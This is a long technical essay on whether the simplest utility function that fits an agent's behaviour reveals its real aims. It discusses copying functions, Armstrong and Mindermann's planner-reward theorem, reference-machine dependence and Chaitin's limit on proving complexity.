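One reply to Ngo objected that randomness is complicated by definition. Ngo answered that a random agent is simple if it can consult a randomness oracle (a source of random bits), and that such a source is easy to approximate in practice. A further reply distinguished two cases. If the oracle is outside the agent, the utility function can also refer to it, and can simply reward the agent for doing whatever the oracle indicates. If the agent instead has its own pseudo-random number generator, a short program whose output only looks random, the reply conceded part of Ngo's point, since no utility function that fits such an agent would give it the usual instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which are useful for almost any purpose. This second agent is interesting for Freeman's argument because its behaviour is neither strictly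 random nor purposeful.

Another commenter observed that random acts can be consistent with a simple goal. In rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent, someone who only wants to win should play at random. Ngo replied that he had meant randomness that doesn't serve the agent's goal. The commenter also suggested labelling each act in the history with the way the agent produced it, so that a simple function could count the acts labelled "random". Ngo answered that other agents would need other labels, such as for following moral rules or choosing acts in alphabetical order. He said the labels would have to cover every possible way of thinking, so one might as well study the ways of thinking directly. The commenter accepted that such labels go against the purpose of utility functions, which is to explain acts by how desirable their expected consequences are.

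This objection is a bigger problem for a universal theorem than for Freeman's empirical claim. A theorem that contrived functions are never the simplest would have to exclude agents that act entirely at random, but we can find out whether people are such agents only by observing them. People who act partly at random are a greater problem for Freeman, because an observer must decide which of their acts were mistakes.

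### Short functions that say little about wants

Another objection is that a system's utility function may be fairly short and still not show what the system wants. One LessWrong commenter used the example of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The commenter wrote that it is probably possible to find a reasonably concise *energy function* for such a network. This function would assign a number to each possible state of the calculation, with the lowest number going to the state the network actually reaches.

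One such function is easy to write down. If the network turns an input x into an output f(x), let:

E(x, y) = the distance between y and f(x)

For a given x, E is smallest when y = f(x), so running the network minimises E and maximises the utility function −E. A program for −E needs the network's weights (the numbers set by training) and a few extra lines, so it is about as long as the network's description. But −E refers only to inputs, outputs and weights, and we can infer little from it about what the characters in the model's text want or what the system will do in the long run.

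This version of E is a copying utility function, so a definition of "contrived" that covers copying functions would also cover E. The commenter anticipated a related reply, that a meaningful utility function should be much shorter than the policy. They expected that approximate energy functions could also meet that condition and still reveal little about long-term behaviour. If so, a function can be short, fairly accurate and not contrived without describing anything we would recognise as a goal.

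Someone else in the discussion largely agreed and suspected that the same might be true of human brains. An unfamiliar mathematical theory might predict a person's movements very compactly, and this commenter would happily switch to it for prediction. Until someone finds such a theory, people have to model each other in terms of familiar things such as money and prestige. This answer is reasonable for prediction but less helpful to Freeman, who wanted utility functions to help people get what they want. For that purpose, the simplest function must also be about the right things, and premises 1 to 3 don't guarantee this.

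### Whether anything can count as an optimiser

In another LessWrong discussion, one participant raised a further objection based on the choice of reference machine: any system is an optimiser relative to some coding scheme. Suppose a rock rolls down a hill and stops in a ditch. In a code that has a very short word for "rock in this ditch", the rock has moved the world towards a state with a short description, so an observer could describe it as pursuing a simple goal. On this view, whether a system optimises anything depends on both the system and the code.

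Another participant replied that the choice of code is more constrained than this. Because an interpreter can translate between any two reference machines, a code that gives a very complicated goal a short description must come from a machine that itself takes a long description. The participant argued that no physical system could implement the most extreme of these codes. The first participant answered that even a short interpreter allows very different priors. Thirty bits are enough to change a weight by a factor of about a billion.

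An observer can prevent the worst abuses by choosing the code before watching the system, so that nobody can add a word for the ditch after seeing where the rock stops. The first participant accepted that a code fixed in advance limits what can count as a goal, but thought that fixing the code amounts to deciding beforehand which properties of the world are eligible. Freeman's claim can then be tested against behaviour, but the result will hold only relative to the chosen code.

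## What can be proved about utility functions that copy behaviour

Utility functions that copy behaviour are a good test of Freeman's premise 2, that contrived functions are the simplest only when behaviour is random, because we can calculate their length to within a constant. Copying functions are short whenever the behaviour they copy has a short description, as orderly behaviour does.

### The length of a copying function

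Nobody in the 2011 thread gave the argument that follows, and it does not come from a published paper. It rests on the definitions already introduced and on four assumptions:

- The agent follows a computable policy p and never acts at random. Anyone who knows what the agent has observed can then work out its past acts, so p only has to turn a list of observations into the next act.
- The planner R is one fixed program, which includes a model of the environment and a rule for breaking ties. It always picks an act with the highest expected utility.
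- A utility function fits if R turns it into p. The constant utility function therefore fits only the single policy that the tie-breaking rule produces.
- R looks a limited number of steps ahead and considers finitely many acts and observations, so a best act always exists.

The last assumption excludes some functions for which no policy is optimal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should eventually take a certain act but always does better to take it one step later. A planner that looked infinitely far ahead would have nothing to output under that function.

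The first step is to write a program for the copying function. We take the shortest program for p and add an instruction to go through a history, check each act against p, and return 1 if they all match and 0 if they don't. The instruction is the same for every policy. If it is c bits long, then:

K(copying function for p) ≤ K(p) + c

This function fits whatever R's model of the environment is, because following p is certain to earn 1 and any departure from p is certain to earn 0.

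For the second step, let U be any utility function that fits. We can then describe p indirectly, by writing down the program for R, the program for U, and a short instruction to run the first on the second. The shortest description of p cannot be longer than this one, so if the instruction takes c′ bits:

K(p) ≤ K(U) + K(R) + c′

Putting the two together gives:

K(copying function for p) ≤ K(U) + K(R) + c + c′

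This holds for every U that fits, including the simplest, so the copying function is longer than the simplest one by at most the length of the planner plus a constant.

This bound does not depend on the length of the record. An observer who has seen only some of the agent's acts doesn't know p, because many policies agree with the record. But if a function U fits the record, R turns U into one of these policies, and the copying function for that policy also fits. So at every stage, some copying function is within K(R) + c + c′ bits of the simplest function that fits.

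The bound so far compares single functions, but Freeman's claim that copying functions "dominate" is about total weight. If there are only finitely many possible histories, a standard result called the coding theorem extends the bound to totals. The copying function for p then has at least 2^(−K(R)) of the total weight of all functions that fit p, up to a constant factor. For a planner of 500 bits, this guaranteed share is tiny, so the theorem does not prove that copying functions dominate.

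### Orderly behaviour and premise 2

Suppose a guest takes the first-named fruit at the first offer, the second-named at the second, and keeps alternating all year. His policy and his copying function each take about a line to describe. A taste for ripe fruit would also fit if R included the belief that the riper fruit alternates in the same way. Without some such belief, any function that fits must contain the alternation in some form, and it is hard to see how it could be much shorter than the copying function. So the simplest function that fits this guest is probably a copying function or something very like one, even though his behaviour is entirely predictable.

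This is a counterexample to premise 2, at least if "contrived" covers copying functions. Kennaway's complaint was about assigning 1 to whatever a system does and 0 to the rest, which is what a copying function does. But Freeman may have had only tables in mind, since his example was a preference for sneezing at a particular second. A long table of unrelated entries does indicate random behaviour.

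Random behaviour doesn't favour contrived functions over purposeful ones either. A record of n coin tosses almost certainly takes about n bits to describe, so by the reasoning of the second step, every function that fits it, contrived or purposeful, needs at least roughly n − K(R) bits.

Freeman's conclusion could still be true without premise 2. The bound allows a purposeful function to be shorter than the copying function by up to the length of the planner, and a planner that encodes a lot of information about the world could be long.

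### The same guest with a known and an unknown planner

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the planner. Suppose a guest has a plain aim that takes 60 bits to describe. His planner takes 500 bits, mostly for his beliefs about waiters and fruit. The shortest program for his policy takes 200 bits, and turning it into a copying function adds 20.

If the observer already knows the planner, only the utility functions need describing. The plain aim takes 60 bits and the copying function takes 220, so the plain aim is 160 bits shorter and has about 10^48 times the weight, however long the observer watches.

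If the observer must also describe the planner, the copying function no longer needs the guest's elaborate planner. It can use a trivial planner that always takes the act with the highest reward at the present step. Suppose this planner takes 30 bits to describe. It works with a step-by-step version of the copying function, which gives a point for each act that agrees with the policy. We can assume this version is also 220 bits long.

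| Explanation | Utility function | Planner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain aim with the guest's own planner | 60 bits | 500 bits | 560 bits |
| Copying function with "maximise this step" | 220 bits | 30 bits | 250 bits |

The copying pair is now simpler by 310 bits, because the 500 bits for the guest's beliefs and methods now count against the plain aim. The guest and his behaviour are the same as before.

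People who say that goals are simpler than behaviour usually have the first calculation in mind. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function usually describes a task much more succinctly than a policy does, especially if the task needs planning. "Win at chess" is far shorter than a list of good replies to every position, but getting moves from it also requires a program that plays chess. Freeman's claim is therefore much easier to defend if we can take as given how people pursue their aims and what they believe.

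### A theorem about tables

We can prove something close to what Freeman said for one type of contrived function. This argument, too, is derived from standard facts and is not a published result. It concerns table utility functions whose description includes a *window*, the number of acts the table covers. An observer who made up a table to fit the first n acts would set the window to n.

The argument again assumes that the agent follows a computable policy p. It also assumes strict consistency and a real choice at every step.

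Let w(n) be the total weight of all tables with a declared window of n acts, whether or not they fit the agent. The whole prior sums to at most 1, so w(1) + w(2) + w(3) and so on also sum to at most 1. A computer can approximate these totals from below by running all programs side by side and adding to w(n) whenever one of them prints a table with window n. Any weights with these two properties can serve as the basis for a code in which the number n takes about log2(1/w(n)) bits. The shortest description of n can't be longer than that by more than some constant d, so K(n) ≤ log2(1/w(n)) + d, which rearranges to:

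w(n) ≤ 2^d × 2^(−K(n))

The copying function for p fits the record at every stage, and its weight does not depend on n. The tables' share of the weight of all functions that fit is therefore at most:

2^d × 2^(−K(n)) / 2^(−K(copying function for p))

Only finitely many numbers have descriptions shorter than any given length, so K(n) eventually exceeds every limit and the share tends to zero.

The bound falls slowly as n grows, because for most numbers K(n) is only a little more than log2(n). For a record of a million acts, K(n) is about 20 to 30 bits. The decline is also uneven, because a round number such as 10^100 has a much shorter description than most numbers of similar size. With the 220-bit copying function of the worked example, the bound falls below one half only when K(n) passes 221 + d. That would require an n of around sixty digits, which is more acts than any record of anyone's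 behaviour will ever contain.

The bound is this weak partly because it counts every table with the right window, including those that don't fit the agent at all. A more realistic rival is the table that rewards following p for the first n acts and is indifferent afterwards. Describing it takes everything needed to describe the copying function, plus a description of n, so it is about K(n) bits longer. After a million acts, it has between a millionth and a billionth of the copying function's weight. But this compares the copying function with only one table, so it doesn't prove anything about the whole class.

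A table whose window is shorter than the record of n acts is indifferent to some of the recorded acts, so it does not strictly fit. A table with a longer window may fit. For example, "Follow p for the first 10^100 acts" is formally a table, has a description only slightly longer than the copying function's, and will fit every record that anyone ever collects. The combined weight of all tables with windows of n acts or more still tends to zero as n grows, because the weights of all tables sum to at most 1 and this is what remains after removing the tables with shorter windows. But it tends to zero more slowly than any rate a computer could calculate, because huge numbers can have short descriptions.

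This is a theorem of the kind Kennaway asked for, with a mathematical definition of what makes a function contrived. It proves less than Freeman wanted, because the function it shows to be shorter than the tables is the copying function, which is also contrived. It also does not apply to a guest who tosses coins, since no computable policy generates his choices and so there is no copying function of fixed length to compare with the tables.

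### What Armstrong and Mindermann proved

Observers rarely know how a person plans, so in practice the comparison between pairs of planners and reward functions matters more. Armstrong and Mindermann first prove a *no-free-lunch theorem* about such pairs, meaning a proof that no method of inference can succeed without assumptions. The theorem shows that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. It also shows that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce the behaviour.

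To show how much harm this could do, they use a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about *regret*, which is the gap between the best score a helper could have achieved under the person's reward function and the score it achieved. Whatever the helper does, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. Suppose the best plan would score 10 and the worst 0. A helper whose plan scores 7 has a regret of 3. If the person's true reward function is the negative, the best possible score is 0 and the helper gets −7, so its regret is 7. The two regrets always add up to 10, so one of them is at least 5.

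Researchers usually get around no-free-lunch theorems by giving more weight to simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this doesn't work here. Their argument uses the three planner-reward pairs in the earlier table, which they call *degenerate*: the indifferent planner with zero reward, the greedy planner with a reward for copying the policy, and the anti-greedy planner with a penalty for copying it.

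An observer can build all three from any pair that fits by running the pair's planner on its reward function to get the policy, then wrapping the policy in a few lines of code. A fourth operation puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call a computer language *c-reasonable* if none of these four operations lengthens a pair's description by more than c bits. A language is "reasonable" if c seems intuitively low enough.

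Their Proposition 3 now has a short proof. The shortest pair that fits the person's policy can be turned into any of the degenerate pairs. In a c-reasonable language this adds at most c bits, so each degenerate pair is within c bits of the shortest. This bound is similar to the copying bound above, but it has no K(R) term because the length of every pair now includes the planner.

Proposition 4 follows from the operation with the minus signs. For every pair that describes a person sensibly, there is another of nearly the same length in which the person wants exactly the opposite and is bad at getting it. A guest who likes ripe fruit and is good at choosing it behaves just like a guest who hates ripe fruit and always chooses wrongly. A waiter who wanted to please the guest but accepted the second explanation would bring him unripe fruit.

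Opposite goals can explain the same act even without a perverse planner. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even better. They suggest that examining the algorithm she used could show which explanation is right. This would require knowing what the parts of the algorithm stood for, which is much harder with a brain than with a program whose variables have descriptive names.

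Both propositions depend on the language being "reasonable". Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the informal version of their theorem is false in some languages. For example, one could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is enormously long. They exclude such languages by assumption, and acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an old open problem. The assumption is plausible for ordinary programming languages, because a greedy planner needs only a loop over the available acts and a comparison, and a minus sign adds almost no length.

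A degenerate pair "within c bits" of the sensible pair may still be longer than it. If c is 30, Proposition 3 allows the sensible pair to be 30 bits shorter than every degenerate one, which would give it about a billion times the weight of each. Similarly, if the two minus signs in Proposition 4 add ten bits, the pair without them has about a thousand times the weight, which many people would regard as good enough odds. But the sensible pair might be the one with the minus signs, since engineers often describe a task as minimising a cost, and a language built for them might make the backwards guest the shorter one.

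Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't remove the difficulty, according to the paper. One could penalise programs for running slowly as well as for being long, but the planner that always outputs the policy runs about as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available act, unless it may read the reward function's source code. In that case it can detect that the code is a wrapper around a policy, and run the policy only once. Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward function also fails, since every degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be of similar length would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that, for instance, used the first pair on weekdays and the second at weekends.

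Armstrong presents the argument less formally in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. An editor's note there summarises his answer to whether machine learning could learn people's biases and rewards at the same time: "Not without more assumptions." The paper calls these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Because people often agree about what others want, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share such assumptions and didn't get them from observation.

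### Whether the sensible pair is longer

An observer who relies on simplicity would go badly wrong only if the sensible pair were well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give three arguments.

The first is that a sensible pair is more complex than it feels. Psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of people's own social security numbers, affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of this bias and of every other bias, in every situation.

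The second argument is that a sensible pair contains information that is not in the policy. Two people can know everything about how a third person behaves and still disagree about which of that person's acts were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one sensible pair means settling many such questions, and each answer adds bits of information.

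Third, people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to infer what someone wants from their behaviour, and they have not found one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, accepted the proofs about degenerate pairs but not these three arguments. He proposed the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, that the sensible pair is itself the shortest way to generate the person's policy. If so, the policy inside a degenerate pair would be written as the sensible planner and reward function, and the degenerate pair would be slightly longer than the sensible pair because of the extra code around them. This is consistent with Proposition 3, since the extra code may well be under c bits.

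The worked example assumed that the guest's policy had a 200-bit description that bypassed his aim. Suppose instead that the shortest description of his behaviour describes his aim and his planner, and takes 560 bits. Then the copying function takes 580 bits and the copying pair 610, so the plain aim is still 50 bits shorter when the observer has to describe the planner too. We can't tell from the derivations above which of these cases is typical, because they only give upper bounds on K(p).

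The hypothesis is plausible for some agents. Probably no description of perfect chess play is shorter than an instruction to search all possible continuations for a win, which combines an aim and a planner. The hypothesis is less obviously true of people, who have habits, moods and half-remembered advice.

Kokotajlo answered the first of the three arguments by saying that a sensible pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy, if the policy is complex too. He answered the second by saying that every way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy does. For example, a long row of nines can be described by a short phrase giving the number of digits. The phrase also contains, in a sense, information about how to spell "digits", but it is still shorter than the row. He answered the third by saying that physicists haven't found a complete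 theory either, and few people conclude that simplicity is a bad guide in physics.

He took the comparison with physics further. A physical theory consists of laws and initial conditions, and one can build degenerate versions of it, just as one can with planners and rewards. For example, one could put the whole history of the world into the initial conditions. He argued that if Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning were sound, simplicity couldn't identify the laws of nature either. He added that Occam's razor would be useless everywhere if a theory with two minus signs that cancel out were a serious rival to the original.

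Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, and that with unlimited data and computing power they would succeed. Someone with the same resources who observed people would know their whole policy but still not know what they wanted. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes attributing preferences to someone in order to predict them from doing so in order to satisfy them. This answers part of the objection, because two theories that differ only by cancelling minus signs make the same predictions. A physicist needn't care which one is true, but a waiter who wants to please the guest must. Kokotajlo pointed out, however, that physicists also want to know what would have happened if things had been different, and for that they too need the right division into laws and initial conditions.

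Armstrong's main answer concerned the information in human biases. With a sensible pair, one can calculate how far a person's behaviour in every situation falls short of the best behaviour by their own reward function. He called this the *bias function*. For a real person it is intricate, and would show, for example, that paying more for better chocolate is reasonable but paying more because of a social security number is not. The degenerate pairs have trivial bias functions. In the first two, the person never falls short, and in the third they do as badly as possible at every step.

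A sensible pair generates both the policy and the bias function, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that generates both. Armstrong compared this to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture and a second, complicated picture must be larger than a file that unpacks into the first alone, unless the second picture can be derived from the first. So the sensible pair is longer than the policy, and therefore longer than the degenerate pairs, unless some short program turns a policy into its bias function.

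Kokotajlo replied that this assumed what Armstrong needed to prove. If the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the policy, then the policy's shortest program already contains the planner and the reward function, and the bias function adds almost no length. Armstrong agreed that this might be true, but he thought the claim needed support, and that the failure to find any simple way to derive biases from policies was evidence against it.

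The failure of philosophers and economists to extract people's biases from their behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because "simple" here means having a short description. Their failure is better evidence about what is easy to compute. The instruction "Find the shortest program for this policy and separate its planner from its reward function" is short, but no general method exists for finding shortest programs, so nobody could have followed it even if it would give the correct separation. Armstrong is still right that the hypothesis needs positive support, and nobody in the exchange offered much. Another participant thought that many divisions into planner and reward would have about the same length as the correct one, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the correct one were the shortest.

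Armstrong also said that the three degenerate pairs are not the main problem, because about two extra bits of information would exclude them. Other pairs that are almost as degenerate would then take their place. He expected that anyone who kept adding information until only the sensible pair was left would in effect have written that pair by hand.

Kokotajlo did not believe his own hypothesis, and claimed only that the paper had failed to refute it. He gave one example in its favour. Suppose someone says they care about the poor but gives little, and gives it conspicuously and to ineffective charities. A concern for the poor plus a list of excuses would explain this, but a wish to look generous would explain it more simply. Many people would prefer the simpler explanation, and would take it as a discovery about what the person wants. But Kokotajlo suspected that a mature science of the brain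 would describe people in terms of many components, which would not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which components to count as someone's aims, and he thought the answer might depend on philosophical questions about what rationality is.

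## How the choice of language limits the theorems

The bounds on copying functions, tables and degenerate pairs all contain constants whose size depends on the reference machine. Theorists usually ignore these constants, because changing the machine can't alter description lengths by more than a fixed amount. That amount matters for Freeman's claim, because the gap between two rival utility functions may be only a few hundred bits and need not grow as the observer keeps watching.

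### The invariance theorem

Suppose A and B are two reference machines, and the shortest interpreter that lets A run B's programs is i bits long. Putting this interpreter in front of B's shortest program for an object x gives:

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + i

If the shortest interpreter in the other direction is j bits long, then K_B(x) ≤ K_A(x) + j. Neither i nor j depends on x, so the two description lengths of any object differ by at most the larger of i and j, a result called the *invariance theorem*.

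When we compare two objects, the allowance is i + j, because changing machines can lengthen one description and shorten the other. If the interpreters take 300 and 400 bits, an object that is simpler by more than 700 bits on one machine is also simpler on the other, but a smaller difference can reverse.

A gap that grows without limit will eventually exceed any such allowance. For example, a table of n coin tosses almost certainly needs about n bits on either machine, give or take a constant, so a long enough table needs more bits than any particular purposeful function on both machines. The theorem about tables holds whichever machine is used for a similar reason, although the number of acts it requires can vary enormously between machines.

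When the observer already knew the guest's planner, by contrast, the 160-bit lead of the guest's plain aim over the copying function never grows. A text of twenty characters takes 160 bits, and most working interpreters are far longer, so the lead could disappear on another ordinary machine.

### A machine built to favour one function

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a drastic example of how far a machine can distort the universal prior. A million coin tosses produce a string s. On an ordinary machine, the shortest program for s is almost certainly about a million bits long, so the probability of s is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine outputs s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with a 1, the machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is still universal, since it can run every ordinary program by adding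 one bit to the front, but it gives s a probability of more than one half.

The same construction works for utility functions, and reserving more bits makes it stronger. For any function f that fits the guest's choices, there is a machine that reads up to ten bits of its program before doing anything else. As soon as it reads a 0, it stops reading and computes f. If all ten bits are 1s, it runs the rest as an ordinary program. The chance that a random program begins with ten 1s is 1/1,024, so f has a weight of at least 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. The weights of all the functions that fit add up to at most 1, so f also has at least this share of their total.

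| Reserved bits | Smallest possible share of f |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% |

Reserving enough bits brings the share as close to 100% as one likes. On each of these machines, f has a one-bit description.

The construction works for any f. Contrived functions dominate if f is a table of the guest's choices, but have less than a thousandth of the weight if f is the taste for ripe fruit. So for any record that both kinds of function fit, whether contrived functions dominate depends on the choice of universal machine. The theorem Kennaway asked for therefore has to name a machine or restrict the choice of machines.

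The rigged machine is in a way a cheat, because whoever builds it has to know f already and chooses the language to favour it. Further observation removes this bias only in some cases. All functions other than f lose the same factor of 1,024, so their weights relative to each other don't change. If f is a table of a thousand acts, it stops fitting strictly at the next act, and the observer is back to the weights of the ordinary machine. But if f fits the guest's whole policy, nothing he does will ever count against it, and the bias is permanent.

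### The search for a natural machine

Most people would say that 2^(−1,000,000) is a better answer than one half for the probability of the million tosses. Müller looked for a mathematical reason to prefer it. He started from the fact that the rigged machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs all million bits of s to imitate the rigged one. This suggests that unnatural machines may be the ones that are hard to imitate.

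To make this precise, he imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine one at a time. After reading each bit, the machine behaves like a machine, often a different one, that hasn't read anything yet. For instance, the rigged machine turns into the ordinary one after reading a 1. The process skips any bit that would make the machine no longer universal, so it is a random walk from one universal machine to another. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, regardless of where it started, these shares would be natural weights for the machines. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give each string a probability that didn't depend on the choice of machine.

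Müller proves that the walk does not settle down. He constructs an endless sequence of universal machines in which the first turns into the second with probability 1/2, the second into the third with probability 3/4, the third into the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the sequence forever and never returning. This makes the long-run share of every machine zero.

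The method does work for some smaller collections of machines. In one of Müller's examples, every machine has a "reset" word that makes it go back to imitating one particular universal machine. The walk keeps returning there, so its probabilities settle. But someone has to choose the word and the machine, and different choices give different probabilities.

Müller argues that every other attempt will face a similar problem, because one can always rename the things that the strings describe. Suppose we pass the output of every machine in a collection through a dictionary that swaps the taste for ripe fruit with the copying function for the circular ranking. The renamed machines imitate each other exactly as easily as the originals did. A method based only on how easily machines imitate each other therefore gives us no reason to prefer the originals. To prefer them, we would have to say which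 objects deserve short names, which is what we hoped to learn from the method.

### When the machine also shapes the agent's beliefs

The choice of machine affects the observer's prior, and if the agent's own beliefs come from a universal prior, it also affects how the agent behaves. Leike and Hutter study this for the theoretical agent AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015).

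Someone who uses the universal prior to predict a computable sequence of bits makes a limited number of mistakes, at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's description length. Changing the machine that defines the prior therefore adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because it may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the *dogmatic prior*. For any computable policy, such as "take the first-named fruit", there is an environment that is normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives it reward again once it departs from it. Some universal machines give this environment about half the weight, and give the ordinary mixture of environments a much smaller weight, proportional to some small number ε. AIXI will then follow the policy for as long as it expects a reward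 of more than ε from doing so. It never learns that departing from the policy wouldn't end its rewards, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations as long as it follows the policy. In one of their illustrations, AIXI gets a point for each bit it predicts correctly, but a dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

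Their *indifference prior* applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of every program as a mask and uses it to scramble the agent's first m actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all masks, the agent's observations don't depend on its actions, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior*, which stops the variant AIXItl from acting at all.

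The dogmatic environment is much like a copying utility function, but it is part of the agent's beliefs, not its wants. A guest with an ordinary taste for ripe fruit and a dogmatic prior might follow almost any computable policy as long as enough ripe fruit kept arriving. If the planner in Freeman's claim has beliefs of this kind, the choice of machine determines both which utility functions fit the behaviour and how much weight each one has.

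Leike and Hutter also consider excluding bad machines by requiring short interpreters in both directions between the machine and some standard one. By their figures, the dogmatic machine needs only about log2(1/ε) extra bits to run ordinary programs, or ten bits if ε is a thousandth. In the other direction, the interpreter has to contain a description of the policy. So the requirement would exclude dogmas about complicated policies, but probably not a dogma as simple as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter also point out that someone still has to choose the standard machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

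An agent can partly escape a bad prior by experimenting. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. A dogmatic guest who did this would eventually take the second-named fruit and find that nothing terrible happens. Experimenting doesn't help the waiter in this way, because no offer, however unusual, will let him tell a guest who likes ripe fruit from one who hates it and always chooses against his own preferences.

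### Simplicity as a subjective starting point

Even if no machine is natural and the measure of simplicity is therefore subjective, it may still be useful. The economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) argue in *Preferring Simplicity* that it is. They describe two commuters who check whether a bus runs in successive twelve-hour periods and record 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means that it ran. Sally picks the simplest theory she can think of, that the bus runs every second period. Lisa cares only about fit, and chooses the theory that the record follows the binary digits of 43/128. Her theory fits all six observations equally well, but it predicts that the bus will run in the next period and then never again.

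In Gilboa and Samuelson's model, an agent repeatedly predicts the next 0 or 1 from a process that is on a list of possible theories. An agent like Sally ranks the theories and always uses the first that the data have not refuted. Any ranking will do, as long as each theory has only finitely many others level with it or ahead of it. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that this agent eventually predicts perfectly, because only finitely many theories rank at least as high as the true one, and the agent drops any of them that makes a wrong prediction. An agent like Lisa, who treats all unrefuted theories alike, is right only half the time.

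The proof works for any order that meets the condition, whether the order comes from program length, taste, social custom or a Bayesian prior. Gilboa and Samuelson write that such notions "need not be 'correct' to be useful". They acknowledge that simplicity depends on language, a point they trace to the philosopher Nelson Goodman and his invented colour words "grue" and "bleen". Their results still hold because they don't rely on any particular measure of simplicity.

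The proof is a good defence of Freeman's prior for someone who wants to predict people, but a poor one for someone who wants to help them, because it allows the agent to settle on a false theory whose predictions always match those of the true one. This does no harm to a commuter, but it could leave the waiter with a copying function.

### Chaitin's theorem

Even if everyone agrees on a machine, there is a limit to what they can prove about description lengths on it, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin discovered in the early 1970s. His theorem is about formal theories, meaning sets of axioms and rules from which a computer can generate every provable statement. For any such theory that proves no falsehoods about programs, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove, of any specific object, that its description length is greater than L, even though this is true of all but finitely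 many objects.

The proof uses a program that generates the theory's provable statements until it reaches one of the form "K(x) > L", for any x, and then prints that x. The program contains the axioms, the instructions for searching and the number L. Suppose, for illustration, that the axioms and instructions take 10,000 bits and L is 20,000. Writing down 20,000 takes well under a hundred bits, so the whole program is shorter than 10,100 bits. If the search succeeded, this program would print an object whose shortest program is longer than 20,000 bits. That is impossible, so the theory can't prove "K(x) > L" for any x. For utility functions, the program runs the function it finds on a history instead of printing it, and the argument is otherwise the same.

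It is harder to prove that a function is complex than that it is simple. One short program is enough to prove that a function is simple, but to prove that a contrived function needs a program of at least 150 bits, one has to rule out every shorter program, including those that run so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever finish.

Freeman's claim needs both kinds of proof, because it says that purposeful functions are short and contrived ones are long. Proving only that a contrived function is longer than a purposeful one by some margin does not avoid the limit. A description length is never negative, so a proof that the margin exceeds L bits would also prove that the contrived function takes more than L bits.

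For functions as short as those in these examples, the number of shorter programs may be a bigger obstacle than Chaitin's theorem. If L is in the thousands, the theorem does not rule out a proof that some function takes 150 bits. But such a proof would have to exclude about 2^150 shorter programs, too many to check one by one. Adding axioms can raise L, but each new theory has its own limit.

### What can still be proved

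Chaitin's theorem limits what can be proved about the complexity of specific objects, but many statements about whole classes of objects can still be proved. For example, the counting argument about coin tosses holds on every machine, because the number of short programs is always limited. Changing the machine only changes which records have short programs. If someone tosses a fair coin a thousand times, we can be more than 99.9% sure that any program producing the record needs at least 990 bits, even if we can never prove it.

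The copying bound and Armstrong and Mindermann's propositions also hold on every machine that meets their assumptions, though the constants vary. These relative bounds limit how much longer one description can be than another, and proving them doesn't require knowing either length.

A third option is to give up universal machines and use a more limited language. If every program in the language finishes and only finitely many have a given size, one can prove that a function has no description shorter than a given one by checking every shorter program, or by an argument that covers them all at once. Economists have proved exact results this way, although they usually measure the complexity of a choice rule rather than a utility function.

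### Salant's theorem about choosing from a list

*Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* (Salant, 2011) studies people who choose from a list. Salant was interested in order effects. For example, American Airlines found in 1981 that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time.

Salant's language consists of *automata*, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. An automaton reads the alternatives one at a time. After each one, it either stops and chooses, or moves to a state (possibly the same one) and reads on. If it reaches the end of the list, it has to choose something. Its state is its only memory of what it has read. Salant measures the complexity of a choice rule by the smallest number of states an automaton needs to carry it out.

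Salant proves that the simplest rules, those that need one state, are exactly the *satisficing* rules, under which a person takes the first alternative that is good enough, or the last on the list if none is. "Take the first-named fruit" is the special case in which every fruit is good enough.

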